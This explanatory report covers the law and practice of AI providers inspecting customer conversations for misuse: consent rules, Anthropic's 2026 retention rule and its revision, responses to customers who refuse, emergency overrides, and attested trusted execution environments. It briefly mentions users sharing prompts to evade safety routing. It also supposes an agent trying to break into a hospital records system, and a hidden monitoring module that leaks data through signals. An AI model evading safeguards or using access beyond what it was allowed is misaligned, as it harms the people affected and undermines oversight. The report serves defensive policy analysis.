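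A plaintiff's case is stronger when the provider has actually used the conversations it captured. In August 2026, a federal judge in California considered claims against Otter, which makes an AI notetaker for meetings. Otter argued that it only provided a service at the direction of the account holder or meeting host. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), the judge allowed the eavesdropping claim to proceed because the plaintiffs plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own products. Some federal wiretap claims also survived. MoFo's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers* reports that the plaintiffs tried to get around the one-party rule by arguing that taking people's conversations for training was itself a tort, so the host's consent did not protect Otter.

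These rulings do not establish that any company broke the law, because judges at this stage assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and evidence can change the result. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailer's Website Chat Feature* (2026) describes a case that failed because the plaintiff could not show that the retailer had read, or tried to read, her messages while they were in transit. A company may therefore be more exposed to a claim under section 631 if its software scans each message as it arrives than if an employee reads the stored chat a week later, although most people would mind the employee more. Under European law, by contrast, a human reader usually makes the intrusion harder to justify.

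None of these cases concerned a provider that scanned only for misuse. A contract that bars the provider from using conversations for training or sales would help the provider argue that it is an extension of its customer. The contract might help less in a court that considers only what the provider is capable of doing.

The law may change. National Law Review quotes a federal judge who urged California's legislature to "erase the board entirely and start writing something new". Law360's *Calif. Passes Bills To Limit Tracking Suits, Boost Privacy* reports that lawmakers have since sent the governor a bill that would block private suits over website tracking under a key provision of the state's wiretap law.

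### What terms of service can and cannot authorise

Terms of service can bind whoever accepts them and give notice, and in the United States they sometimes establish consent. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit accusing Meta of secretly capturing users' voiceprints, because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he signed up. Consent can also be implied. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 case in which a California appeals court found that a plaintiff had consented by conduct to HSBC's call recording.

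However, people must have had a fair chance to see the terms. Another federal judge in California refused to enforce a clause in xAI's terms for its chatbot, Grok, that would have moved a user's privacy suit to Texas. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. The ruling concerned where to hold the case, but a provider that relies on the same screens to prove consent to monitoring could face the same objection.

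*Eavesdropping by Algorithm* describes the Ninth Circuit's 2022 decision in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, which held that clicking to accept a privacy policy did not count as consent to earlier surveillance. The notice must also describe what actually happens. In a suit against SoundHound, whose voice agent answered calls to a Chipotle restaurant, the plaintiff heard a notice that the call would be recorded. She argues that the notice did not tell her that a separate AI company would receive and use the conversation. She also quotes SoundHound's own privacy policy as evidence that the company used conversations for its own purposes, so a broad policy can help the plaintiff.

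Two cases against OpenAI raise the question more directly. In one, a user claims that ChatGPT's website passed her queries to Meta and Google. OpenAI replied that she had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). In the other, two users object to outside contractors reviewing conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The second case is closer to safety inspection because it concerns people reading chats.

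In the EU, a company can rely less on its terms of service. A request for consent must be separate from other matters, so a sentence deep in the terms does not count. Describing a use of data in the terms is also not enough to make it "necessary" for a contract. Christakis and Swire (2026) argue in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that terms reserving broad rights to the provider are not a credible foundation for trust when conversations contain intimate information. They favour a protected mode in which human review requires the user's consent and a narrowly defined exception. This proposal goes beyond what the GDPR requires.

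### Whether a deployer can agree on behalf of others

An employer or app maker can sign the provider's terms, instruct the provider to scan, and decide which of its own secrets to reveal. In the EU, it cannot consent on behalf of its employees or users. If the legal basis for the inspection is legitimate interests, their consent is not required, but somebody must still tell them about the inspection and deal with their objections. An app maker that wants to rely on consent has to ask its users directly.

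Under the federal Wiretap Act, a deployer that is a party to the conversation can often give the only consent required, but it can be unclear whether the deployer is a party. The patient in *Lisota* said she had called her dentist, not Heartland, the company that ran the dentist's back office, so any consent "was not Heartland's to give". Under California's rule, the other participants must consent as well as the deployer. Getting their consent can be difficult, as a suit against Granola, another AI notetaker, illustrates. Bleicher and Landis report that Granola captures audio from the user's own computer without a visible bot, and that its features for notifying other people are optional. People on the call without a Granola account also cannot opt out of its use of anonymised meeting data.

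A deployer's record of consent can also be wrong. Farley and Saladrigas describe lawsuits over AI tools that recorded medical visits in California. The plaintiffs allege that the tools' notes falsely stated that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. A provider relying on a hospital's assurance should therefore ask how the hospital obtained consent and not accept an AI-written note as proof.

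People who are only mentioned in a chat usually have nobody to represent them. Wiretap law does not require their consent because they are not parties to the conversation, though other laws, such as those on medical records, may protect them. The GDPR covers them even if they have never heard of the AI system. The provider or deployer must weigh their interests against its own and must normally inform them, although it need not contact each person if that would take disproportionate effort. They can object if they find out, but in practice they depend on the company to weigh their interests fairly.

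### A bank's assistant in Germany and California

Suppose a bank gives employees in Frankfurt and Los Angeles an assistant that searches internal rules and drafts letters. Only employees use it, but their messages often mention customers. The assistant does not judge creditworthiness or evaluate employees, so it is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The provider wants to scan every message on arrival, have its staff read flagged conversations, and show some of them to an outside auditor.

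In Germany, the Works Constitution Act also gives the works council, a body elected by the employees, a right of co-determination over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The right depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's objection to ChatGPT because employees used it through private accounts whose data the employer could not access. That reasoning would not apply to the bank's assistant if the bank can see logs or receives alerts about named employees. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act leaves such protections in place. Even with a works council agreement, the bank still needs a valid legal basis under the GDPR.

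The table assumes that the bank has a works council and that California's courts treat the provider as a third party.

| Step | Whose permission is needed in Germany | Whose permission is needed in California |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scanning on arrival | The bank, by contract or instruction, and the works council if the bank can use the results to monitor staff. Employees need notice, but their consent is not the basis. | The bank and the employee typing. Clear notice before first use may establish the employee's consent, but a recorded acceptance is safer. |
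| Human review of flagged chats | The bank and, on the same condition, the works council. Reviewers need a stronger justification than software does, and an Article 9 exception for sensitive data. | The bank, by contract. The employee's earlier consent should cover storage and human review as well as scanning. |
| Sharing with an outside auditor | The bank, if it is the controller, and the works council if the sharing falls outside its existing agreement. The auditor needs a contract limiting its use of the data. | The bank, by contract. The employee's consent should cover disclosure too, because it is uncertain how the Stored Communications Act applies. |

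None of these steps normally requires the consent of customers whom employees mention. The bank still owes its customers confidentiality, so if the audit doesn't need their names, the bank should remove them before an auditor sees the conversations.

The answers change if the bank lets customers type to the assistant. In California, each customer becomes a party to the conversation and needs clear notice of the provider's role before sending the first message. In Germany, the bank has to inform customers and weigh their interests, but the works council has no say over a scan that reveals nothing about employees.

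## Asking customers and users, and responding when they refuse

Once a provider knows whose permission it needs, it has to ask for it and decide what to do if it is refused. The law often leaves that decision to the provider, which can usually decline to serve a business that refuses inspection. Anthropic denied such businesses access to its most capable models in June 2026 and softened its position twelve weeks later.

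### Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a group of approved partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic designated both as Covered Models, its term for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and riskier if misused. The June version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* required anyone using either model, on any platform, to accept that prompts and responses would be kept for at least 30 days. They were then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required longer storage.

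This condition overrode zero data retention (ZDR). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), a research firm's note to business clients, warned that using either model would void a negotiated ZDR agreement for that traffic, and that customers could not opt out. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Under the June policy, employees could read a conversation only if it was flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. lebovic's *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* preserves a copy of that wording. Anthropic has since loosened the policy, which now allows human review through "a controlled access path" and gives a flag for potential harm as one example of when this can happen. Anthropic's instructions in *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* are broader still, allowing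 access "for safety and security purposes". A customer that agreed in June because of the original wording should check what its contract now permits.

Requests to the new models failed if the organisation had not enabled data retention. The service returned an error message that the organisation or workspace "must have data retention enabled", and did not switch to an older model. Earlier Claude models remained available on existing terms. AWS gives Claude Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose conversations are not stored on its Bedrock service, even if the customer's settings would allow storage.

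Customers had little time to test the arrangement. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that a US export directive forced Fable 5 offline within three days. Anthropic later restored both access and the retention rule.

### The objections and the September change

Microsoft reportedly told its employees that its lawyers were evaluating the new retention requirements, which effectively restricted internal use of Fable 5. In *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, Willing (2026) attributes the concern to customer data and confidential information passing through the model.

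Anthropic later described what more than 100 customers had told it. Many work under rules about who may see legally privileged material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. Adding another company that stores sensitive data also means notifying their own customers and changing contracts. According to Anthropic, these organisations generally accepted the value of monitoring, and many already monitored their own staff, but they objected to Anthropic holding the data and to its employees reviewing it. These were mostly large companies, and some supplied endorsements for the replacement, so their views may not represent smaller customers.

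Forrester noted that the 30-day period matched one in a White House order on voluntarily sharing new models with the government, and worried that this brought safety monitoring close to "potential government visibility". It gave no evidence that officials could see customers' conversations, and the order concerned access to models. Still, a government can more easily demand a conversation that has been stored than one that has been deleted.

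The GDPR allows a company to store proprietary data if it has a legal basis and meets its other duties, so CX Today's report that storing such data violates the GDPR is too broad. A bank could still break a promise to its own customers by letting an AI company keep their data.

Some customers supported the original rule. In June, Anthropic published endorsements from security executives at Databricks and Stripe. Stripe later endorsed the replacement too, because it would keep the logs in Stripe's own cloud environment.

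Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Competitors did not follow, and on 19 August OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models, relying on its safety-signal system, Private Safety Processing. The promise covered eligible business customers but not ChatGPT subscribers.

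On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which the customer stores the conversations and Anthropic's software checks them. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

It is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement influenced this. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, had predicted that Anthropic would change course when it saw the effect on revenue, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. But the two announcements were only 13 days apart, and work on a design discussed with more than 100 customers had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement. Competition may have affected the temporary exemption more than the design.

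The exemption reduced safety because Anthropic's software could again check only single requests from the selected customers. Anthropic accepted this gap, which it had introduced retention to close, but limited the risk by choosing who qualified and reserving the right to withdraw the exemption after misuse.

### What applies in December 2026

There are now six Covered Models, and thirty-day retention is still their default. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Microsoft's cloud did not yet support EFS.

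Reports conflict on whether the September exemption included Mythos. CX Today's headline suggests that it did, but the announcement quoted in the article mentions only Fable 5.1. The current version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers temporary ZDR for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but not for any Mythos model, so Mythos was not part of the general exemption. Anthropic's technical documentation states that eligible organisations can use all six models under EFS. Anthropic can also authorise ZDR for a particular customer.

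| Claude models | Default | Temporary ZDR for eligible customers | EFS for eligible customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | 30-day retention | Yes, for internal business applications | Yes |
| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for approved partners only | 30-day retention | No | Yes |
| Other models, such as Opus 5.5 | The customer's existing terms, which may include ZDR | Not needed | Not needed |

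The June setting allowed AWS to share Fable conversations with Anthropic, the model's maker, but by late November AWS no longer did so. AWS staff may review the stored conversations themselves, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. Customers eligible for EFS can get zero data retention (ZDR) instead.

### Asking in a way that allows a real answer

A provider should first make sure that the person who answers has the authority to decide for the customer. At Anthropic, only an organisation's administrators and owners can turn on retention for a workspace, and they must accept additional terms. Other members can only view the setting. AWS lets an organisation block the setting across all its accounts, so an individual developer cannot agree on the organisation's behalf.

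The request should state who will read the data, and the provider should ask again if that changes. AWS did not require new permission when it replaced review by the model's maker with review by its own staff. It treats the June permission as covering the new arrangement because it considers sharing data outside AWS the more permissive choice. But a hospital might disagree if it trusted Anthropic's reviewers and not Amazon's.

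Customers also need to know how to withdraw consent. Turning on retention at Anthropic affects only later requests, and an administrator can normally turn it off again, but not in a workspace that uses the customer's own encryption keys. A hospital that added its own keys for protection might find that it could withdraw only by moving its work elsewhere.

An organisation may also receive the service through a supplier that has already answered the request for consent. Forrester warns that any software vendor could switch to a Mythos-class model before its customers have decided to use one. The hospital should therefore ask its suppliers which models they use and what they have agreed to. Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to extend ZDR to their own business customers, so a supplier may be able to offer the hospital that option.

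None of these procedures includes asking the clerk or the patients for consent. A hospital that wants its clerks to have a choice must give them one itself and provide another way to do the work. For instance, a clerk who does not want the agent to record their messages could book appointments by hand. Consumers have even less room to negotiate, since they cannot obtain ZDR. They can refuse completely only if they stop using the service.

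If a customer refuses, the provider should ask which part it objects to. The customer may object to human readers, to storage outside its own systems, or to the length of storage, and the provider may be able to change that part and still carry out the inspection.

### Responses to a refusal, from mildest to strictest

The mildest response to a refusal is to narrow the inspection. The provider might ask for one night's tool actions, with patients' names removed, instead of a month of conversations. An honest customer loses little by agreeing to this, and the records may be enough to explain an alarm. If the scope is too narrow, investigators will keep asking for more or close cases without an explanation. The two sides can test a proposed scope by applying it to a past incident and checking whether the evidence would have been visible.

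The provider can also let the customer review the flagged material, as both OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems do. Under EFS, the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. That team knows what work was planned and may already have permission to read the material. But the provider then depends on the customer's honesty and diligence. Warning signs include late reports, explanations without evidence, and a customer that dismisses every alert while similar customers confirm some of theirs. A high dismissal rate could also mean that the flagging software is inaccurate, so the provider should check its own alerts before blaming the customer.

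The provider can instead offer a less capable model without the disputed inspection, as Anthropic did in June. The customer keeps a service, and a customer who intends an attack has a weaker model to use. How much an honest customer loses depends on the work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the company's newest public Covered Model with Opus 5.5, which customers can use under ZDR. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on one coding test, and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. The gap was much wider on a test of remote freelance work, where Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%.

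Offering customers who refuse retention a weaker model that is exempt from it stops working as the weaker model catches up. On a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed, while Mythos 5.1, a Covered Model, scored 61.7%. These scores show that the exempt models are no longer clearly weaker than those subject to retention, though they don't measure what an attacker could do with the version of Opus 5.5 that ordinary customers get, which has its safeguards in place. A provider using this response has to keep revising the list of models that require inspection.

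Limiting features is more precise, because a customer could keep the strongest model and lose only its riskiest uses. Fable 5 already does something similar for every customer. When its safeguards detect certain cybersecurity, biology or chemistry requests, they can pass those requests to an older model and tell the user. In June, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A provider could apply stricter limits to customers that refuse inspection.

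Such limits can catch legitimate work, and Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. Users also have a reason to evade the limits. Forrester expects the first document that security teams share about Fable 5 to be a list of prompts that avoid the switch. Complaints from researchers would suggest that the limits are too broad, and a sudden rise in reworded requests would suggest that users are evading them.

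Suspension stops misuse of the account without anyone reading a conversation, so it is useful when harm may be under way. It can also hurt people who did nothing wrong, such as patients waiting for appointments. In an extreme case, the June export order restricted access by people who were not US nationals, but Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone. Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity-security company SecureAuth, told Willing that this was the only option because AI companies do not really know who their users are. His company would benefit from stricter identity checks, but his point is sound, because a provider that can't identify the responsible user has to suspend more people. If many suspended customers win their appeals, or the same activity soon appears on another account, suspension is not working well.

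Ending the contract is appropriate if the customer refuses every form of checking and the danger to others is serious. The provider then stops contributing to the risk, but it can no longer notice what happens next, and the customer may move to a competitor. The threat of ending the contract is also weaker against customers the provider needs to keep. If a provider makes exceptions only for large customers, commercial pressure probably determines who faces inspection. Anthropic's arrangements leave this possibility open, since Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying does not guarantee access.

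The provider should choose among these responses based on the danger to other people and whether a milder step would work. It should not move to a stricter one merely because the customer refused, since most customers that refuse are honest. If an attack seems to be under way, though, it may need to suspend the account first and negotiate afterwards.

### A hospital bound by secrecy

If the hospital refuses to let the provider read the conversations behind the night-time alarm because they contain patients' details, the provider should check whether secrecy law really prevents the inspection. In the United States, Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* allows a hospital to use Covered Models if it accepts 30-day retention. A BAA is the contract that allows Anthropic to handle patients' information. A hospital on the stricter-sounding zero data retention (ZDR)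 setting normally cannot use these models.

The agreement doesn't cover some products, or services bought through another cloud company. Other countries may have stricter secrecy rules, and the hospital may have promised patients more than the law requires. The provider should accept these as reasons to change how it inspects, but not to ignore the alarm.

The most suitable response is for the hospital to review the records itself. Its privacy officer, or someone else who does not report to the security chief, could examine the agent's actions and report whether it tried to enter the patient-records system, which password it used, and whether the activity is continuing. The officer could support these answers with log entries that have patients' names removed.

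While the provider waits for the hospital to answer, it could block security-related requests and leave appointment booking available. If the hospital gives no useful answer by an agreed deadline, the provider could suspend the agent's access to other software. The agent could then no longer act, but clerks could still use it to draft letters. Closing the whole account should come last because much of the harm would fall on patients. An assurance that everything was fine, without any supporting detail, would suggest that the review had failed, especially if the same pattern returned.

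### A government using a model on classified networks

A government may refuse inspection because its conversations are state secrets. Its classified network may not be connected to the provider's systems, and the provider's staff may lack the clearance to read what is on it. The provider then has to settle most questions before it delivers the model.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is relevant, although it began over limits on use rather than a right to inspect. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a threat to the security of its systems. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic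 asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. That designation rested on a different law, so the two rulings do not directly contradict each other. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

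A right to inspect lets the provider check whether a customer is obeying the limits on how it may use the system. Even if Anthropic had obtained its assurances, it would have needed some source of information to know whether the government was keeping them. The majority's reasoning suggests that a government could object to an inspection channel, since a supplier that can see into a classified system may be able to learn secrets from it.

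Review by the customer is therefore the most realistic form of inspection. Officials with the right clearance, working outside the unit that uses the model, could examine the logs and report whether anyone had broken the agreed limits. An inspector general, a watchdog within a US government department, might be suitable. The provider would still have to trust a body inside the government, and would have little reason to rely on its reports if they omitted how many cases the officials had examined or what they had found.

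Before delivery, the provider could also train the model to refuse certain tasks. This would work without later access, but it is a form of influence over the model, which the government objected to. Suspension may be impossible once the model runs on government machines. The remaining choice is to refuse the contract at the start, but the government may then turn to a supplier with fewer conditions.

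### A firm running downloadable weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, which a firm can download and run on its own computers without sending the developer any requests. The developer then has no account to suspend or setting to enforce. The licence could require inspection, but the developer would probably learn of a breach only by accident. The firm can also remove filters or train the model further so that it stops refusing dangerous requests.

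The firm can inspect more than a customer of an online service can. It holds every conversation and can record the model's internal activations, so an honest firm can monitor itself closely without exposing its data to anyone else. But the developer can't tell whether a firm is honest, and a dishonest one can choose not to keep records.

Other parties may have some influence over the firm. If the firm rents computers, the host can set conditions for using them. A hospital that buys a service from the firm can demand logs and the right to bring in an auditor. A regulator can impose legal duties regardless of who made the model. But if the firm owns its computers and uses the model only for its own purposes, the law may be the only way to inspect the model against the firm's wishes.

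The developer's most important decision therefore comes before it publishes the weights, when it can still test the model and withhold them. Every milder response depends on the firm's cooperation, and releasing a later version with stricter terms does not remove the old one from the firm's computers.

Downloadable models also limit how strict other providers can be. After the June dispute, Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer-service AI company LevelAI, advised businesses to work with partners that have their own models or to build models themselves. His company has an interest in that advice, but customers that dislike inspection can follow it. Many will accept inspection to use an online service that is much better than the downloadable models, but as that gap narrows, a strict rule will drive away more of them, including some that the provider most needs to watch.

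### Overriding a refusal in an emergency

Sometimes people could die while a provider waits for consent, for example if an agent is interfering with hospital equipment and nobody at the hospital answers the phone. The provider should start with steps that don't require reading anything, such as stopping the agent's tool actions and preserving existing logs. If those steps end the danger, the provider can discuss access to the conversations later.

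Reading content without consent is easier to justify if someone faces a serious and immediate threat, the content could help protect them, and no less intrusive step would work in time. A general suspicion of misuse should not be enough. The provider also needs a legal basis. European privacy law, for example, provides one for protecting a person's life but sets a stricter condition for health data.

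Existing contracts contain some exceptions to a refusal, such as Anthropic's right to keep flagged conversations even under zero data retention (ZDR), which gives reviewers something to examine. An emergency rule should also set out who can authorise reading and when the permission ends.

Many hospital record systems let a doctor open a restricted file in an emergency after giving a reason, and someone later checks whether the access was justified. An AI provider could adapt this by requiring approval for overriding a refusal from both a senior member of the safety team and a privacy or legal officer who is not part of the investigation. Neither should be responsible for sales to the customer. If only one is available and a delay of even minutes would matter, that person could act alone and get the other's decision within an hour.

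The permission could cover one account and expire automatically after 24 hours. Renewing it should require new evidence and approval from someone more senior. The 24-hour limit is a suggestion, and a provider should adjust it after practising with realistic cases, but access should end unless someone makes a new decision to continue it.

The provider should tell the customer about the override as soon as it can do so without increasing the danger. If the contact person may be the suspect, the provider should notify another officer. Within about a week, a reviewer who took no part in the decision should check the reason for the override, what staff read and whether a milder step would have worked. The reviewer needs the power to restore a wrongly suspended service and to order the deletion of material that staff should not have read.

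A provider should also publish how often it overrides refusals and how often the later review finds no emergency. A rising number of overrides could reflect more attacks, but if reviewers increasingly find no emergency, staff are probably using the procedure to avoid asking.

An inspection procedure works only if the provider can obtain data it can read. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider may have no earlier conversations. If a customer, such as a hospital, holds the only encryption keys, the provider cannot open the files even if its rules allow it to. Customers and providers should therefore agree in advance on a contact who can answer at night, a deputy, and what the provider will shut down if neither responds.

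## Proving which software can read the data

Customers who hold the encryption keys can block access to their stored conversations, but a model needs readable text to produce an answer. While the text is readable, another program on the same machine or an engineer with administrative access could copy it. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, would prevent this in principle, but in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models at the scale and speed they need.

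Their alternative combines a trusted execution environment (TEE) with remote attestation, and several companies now use it in some form. The TEE keeps the machine's operator out, and the attestation shows which software is running inside. A customer can then release its data only to software it has accepted. To inspect something new, the provider has to change that software, and the customer's computer can detect the change.

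### From the chip to an encrypted channel

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, revised October 2026) describes in detail a working system that WhatsApp users can ask to summarise unread messages or suggest wording. Meta designed it so that Meta itself cannot read the messages.

The first layer of protection is isolated memory. The processor runs the AI service in a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, and encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the rest of the server never receives. It also disables debugging tools, so an engineer cannot pause the service to examine it. Even a legitimate inspector who wants to record a model's internal activations can't attach a tool to the running system, so the developers must build the recording function into the software beforehand.

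Before the virtual machine starts, a security processor inside the chip measures the software by computing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "hello world" into one beginning b94d27b9. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible SHA-256 hashes, so nobody can realistically alter a program and keep its hash. In Meta's system, the chip measures the core of the operating system, which checks the next layer against a stored hash, and so on up to the AI service.

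The chip then puts the measurements in a report and signs it. AMD, which makes the processors, fuses a unique secret into each one. The signing key depends on both that secret and the version of the chip's internal software, so a processor running an outdated version can't produce the signature of a current one. Certificates connect the signing key to AMD's master key, and the WhatsApp app already contains the public half of that master key.

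When a user asks for a summary, the app sends the server a random number that must appear in the report, so the server can't reuse an old report. The app checks AMD's signature, the chip's settings and the age of the chip's internal software. It also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has signed the hashes of the server's software to show that they are in a log Cloudflare keeps for Meta. If any check fails, the app sends no messages.

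The report also has to come from the computer at the other end of the connection. Software inside the TEE creates a new pair of encryption keys and puts a hash of the public key in the report. The private key stays inside the TEE, so Meta's other servers can pass the traffic along but can't read it.

For stored data, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an additional step, in which a key-management service releases a decryption key only after checking the attestation. A hospital could use such a service to enforce consent by setting a rule that releases the key to its conversations only to software with a particular hash. It could withdraw consent by deleting the hash from the rule. That would stop future releases of the key, but a program that already had the key could keep using it until it shut down.

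Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, can isolate their memory from the rest of the server and sign their own reports. Meta's virtual machine compares the GPU's report with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they differ. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to attach a GPU without these features to the processor's TEE.

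### A hidden monitoring module

Suppose the hospital's provider runs version 12 of its service in a TEE, and the hospital's computers accept only that version, whose hash begins 7c1e. An engineer at the provider adds a module that copies every message containing the word "password" to a file that staff can read. The provider doesn't tell the hospital. The altered software's hash begins e94b.

That night the agent tries to connect. The hospital's computer sends its random number and receives a correctly signed report with the hash e94b. It finds no match for the hash and closes the connection before sending any referral letters. The hospital's staff see an error the next morning and ask the provider what changed.

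The provider has few ways around this. If it edits the report to show 7c1e, the signature no longer matches. If it replays a report from last week, the random number is wrong. It could leave version 12 in the TEE and run the module elsewhere on the server, but the module would receive only encrypted traffic. If it followed Meta's design, it also couldn't add the module after the check, because that design loads the service once, at start-up, and loading a different version requires a restart and a new measurement.

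The example works because the hospital accepts one specific hash and controls the computer that does the checking. WhatsApp users have neither advantage. Their app accepts any unexpired, unrevoked version that Cloudflare has logged under the right heading, so if Meta logged a version with a monitoring module, the app would connect as usual. Researchers might find the module later. Meta also writes the app and could remove the check in an update, though people who examine the app might notice.

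Meta lets users turn on reports that list what the app sent for processing, the response, and the attestation for every TEE that handled the data. The reports are off by default, but a researcher could use them to show which version of the software read a particular message.

### What a matching hash leaves open

If version 12 had contained the monitoring module from the beginning, its hash would match every time. Attestation only identifies the software, so somebody still has to examine it to find out what it does. Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs but keeps its AI models and system prompts (its standing instructions to the models) private. The log shows when a private file changes, but outsiders can't read the new version.

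A private system prompt can matter because the model can send readable text out of Meta's system. When the model needs current information, it writes a web search query, which leaves the TEE unencrypted and passes through Meta's servers to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, shows the user its exact wording, and lets users turn searching off. It also limits each query to 100 characters and each user prompt to five queries, but the total of 500 characters would be enough for a patient's name and diagnosis if the model put them there.

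Even very short outputs can leak private data if the software sends enough of them. Suppose a safety signal has eight possible categories and four levels of severity, which gives 32 combinations, or 5 bits. A ten-digit patient number takes about 33 bits, so a malicious module could send the whole number in seven signals. A customer should therefore ask how many signals the software can send as well as what each one contains.

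Meta's technical logs are an example of how a provider can restrict such outputs. Text logs leave the TEE only if they match an approved pattern, and the list of patterns is part of the measured software, so changing it changes the hash. Meta also limits how finely its engineers can track the virtual machine's use of processor time and memory, because detailed measurements can reveal something about the data. But it exports the service's own numerical counters without filtering them inside the TEE, because it considers them free of user data. Whether they are depends on what the programmers chose to count, which Meta's staff review.

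Attestation also can't keep a service running. Whoever operates the server can switch the service off, and Meta treats this as the main attack still open to a malicious host system. Meta would itself consider disabling the service if someone found a serious flaw with no fix available. A refused connection could mean that nobody books the hospital's morning appointments, so the hospital needs a fallback. If that fallback is the provider's ordinary service, where staff can read the data, anyone who can block the TEE can push the hospital into using it. Booking by hand would be slower but would not expose the data to those staff.

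### Who approves the next version

Software needs frequent updates, and each one can add or remove an inspection. Whoever approves updates in effect decides what the provider may look for, regardless of what the hospital agreed to when it signed up.

Meta does most of the checking of new software in its own system, and its internal rules require more than one person to review a change. Cloudflare's signature shows that Cloudflare recorded a hash at a certain time, not that the software is safe. Some other logs let outsiders check mathematically that nobody has removed an entry, but users of this one have to trust Cloudflare. Researchers can inspect a new version after its release and object, but they may have to wait if it includes a security fix that a supplier wants to keep secret for a time, typically up to 90 days.

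Meta releases a new base system every week, and each version expires after a few weeks. A hospital that insisted on approving every hash would face about 52 decisions a year for that component alone, and it would lose the service if it fell behind. Keeping an old version indefinitely is also unsafe because attackers learn its flaws, so Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each list is valid for a day. The provider could also withdraw a version that a hospital wanted to keep, and the hospital would have to stop using it.

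A more practical rule would let the hospital accept routine repairs automatically but require the provider to ask for consent again before changing what the software looks for, what information leaves the TEE, or who receives it. Meta's log already has separate entries for some of these things, including the thresholds for "integrity" checks, a term Meta generally uses for enforcing its rules on harmful content. But a provider could mislabel a new scan as a repair, so someone outside the company would need to read the changes. Few hospitals could do this themselves. A group of customers could pay a shared reviewer, and their computers would accept an update only if both the provider and the reviewer had signed it.

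The reviewer would then become a target for pressure, and could delay an urgent fix. To limit the delay, the provider could install an emergency repair immediately and the reviewer could examine it within a few days. After that, the hospital's computers would reject the repair unless it had a second signature. During those days the hospital would be relying on the provider's word, as it does now.

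### What different services can still detect

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers to handle alone. Meta followed with Private Processing in 2025 and has since added Incognito Chat, a mode for private conversations with its AI assistant. Confer is an AI chat service from Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper describes a design for others to build on rather than a service with users.

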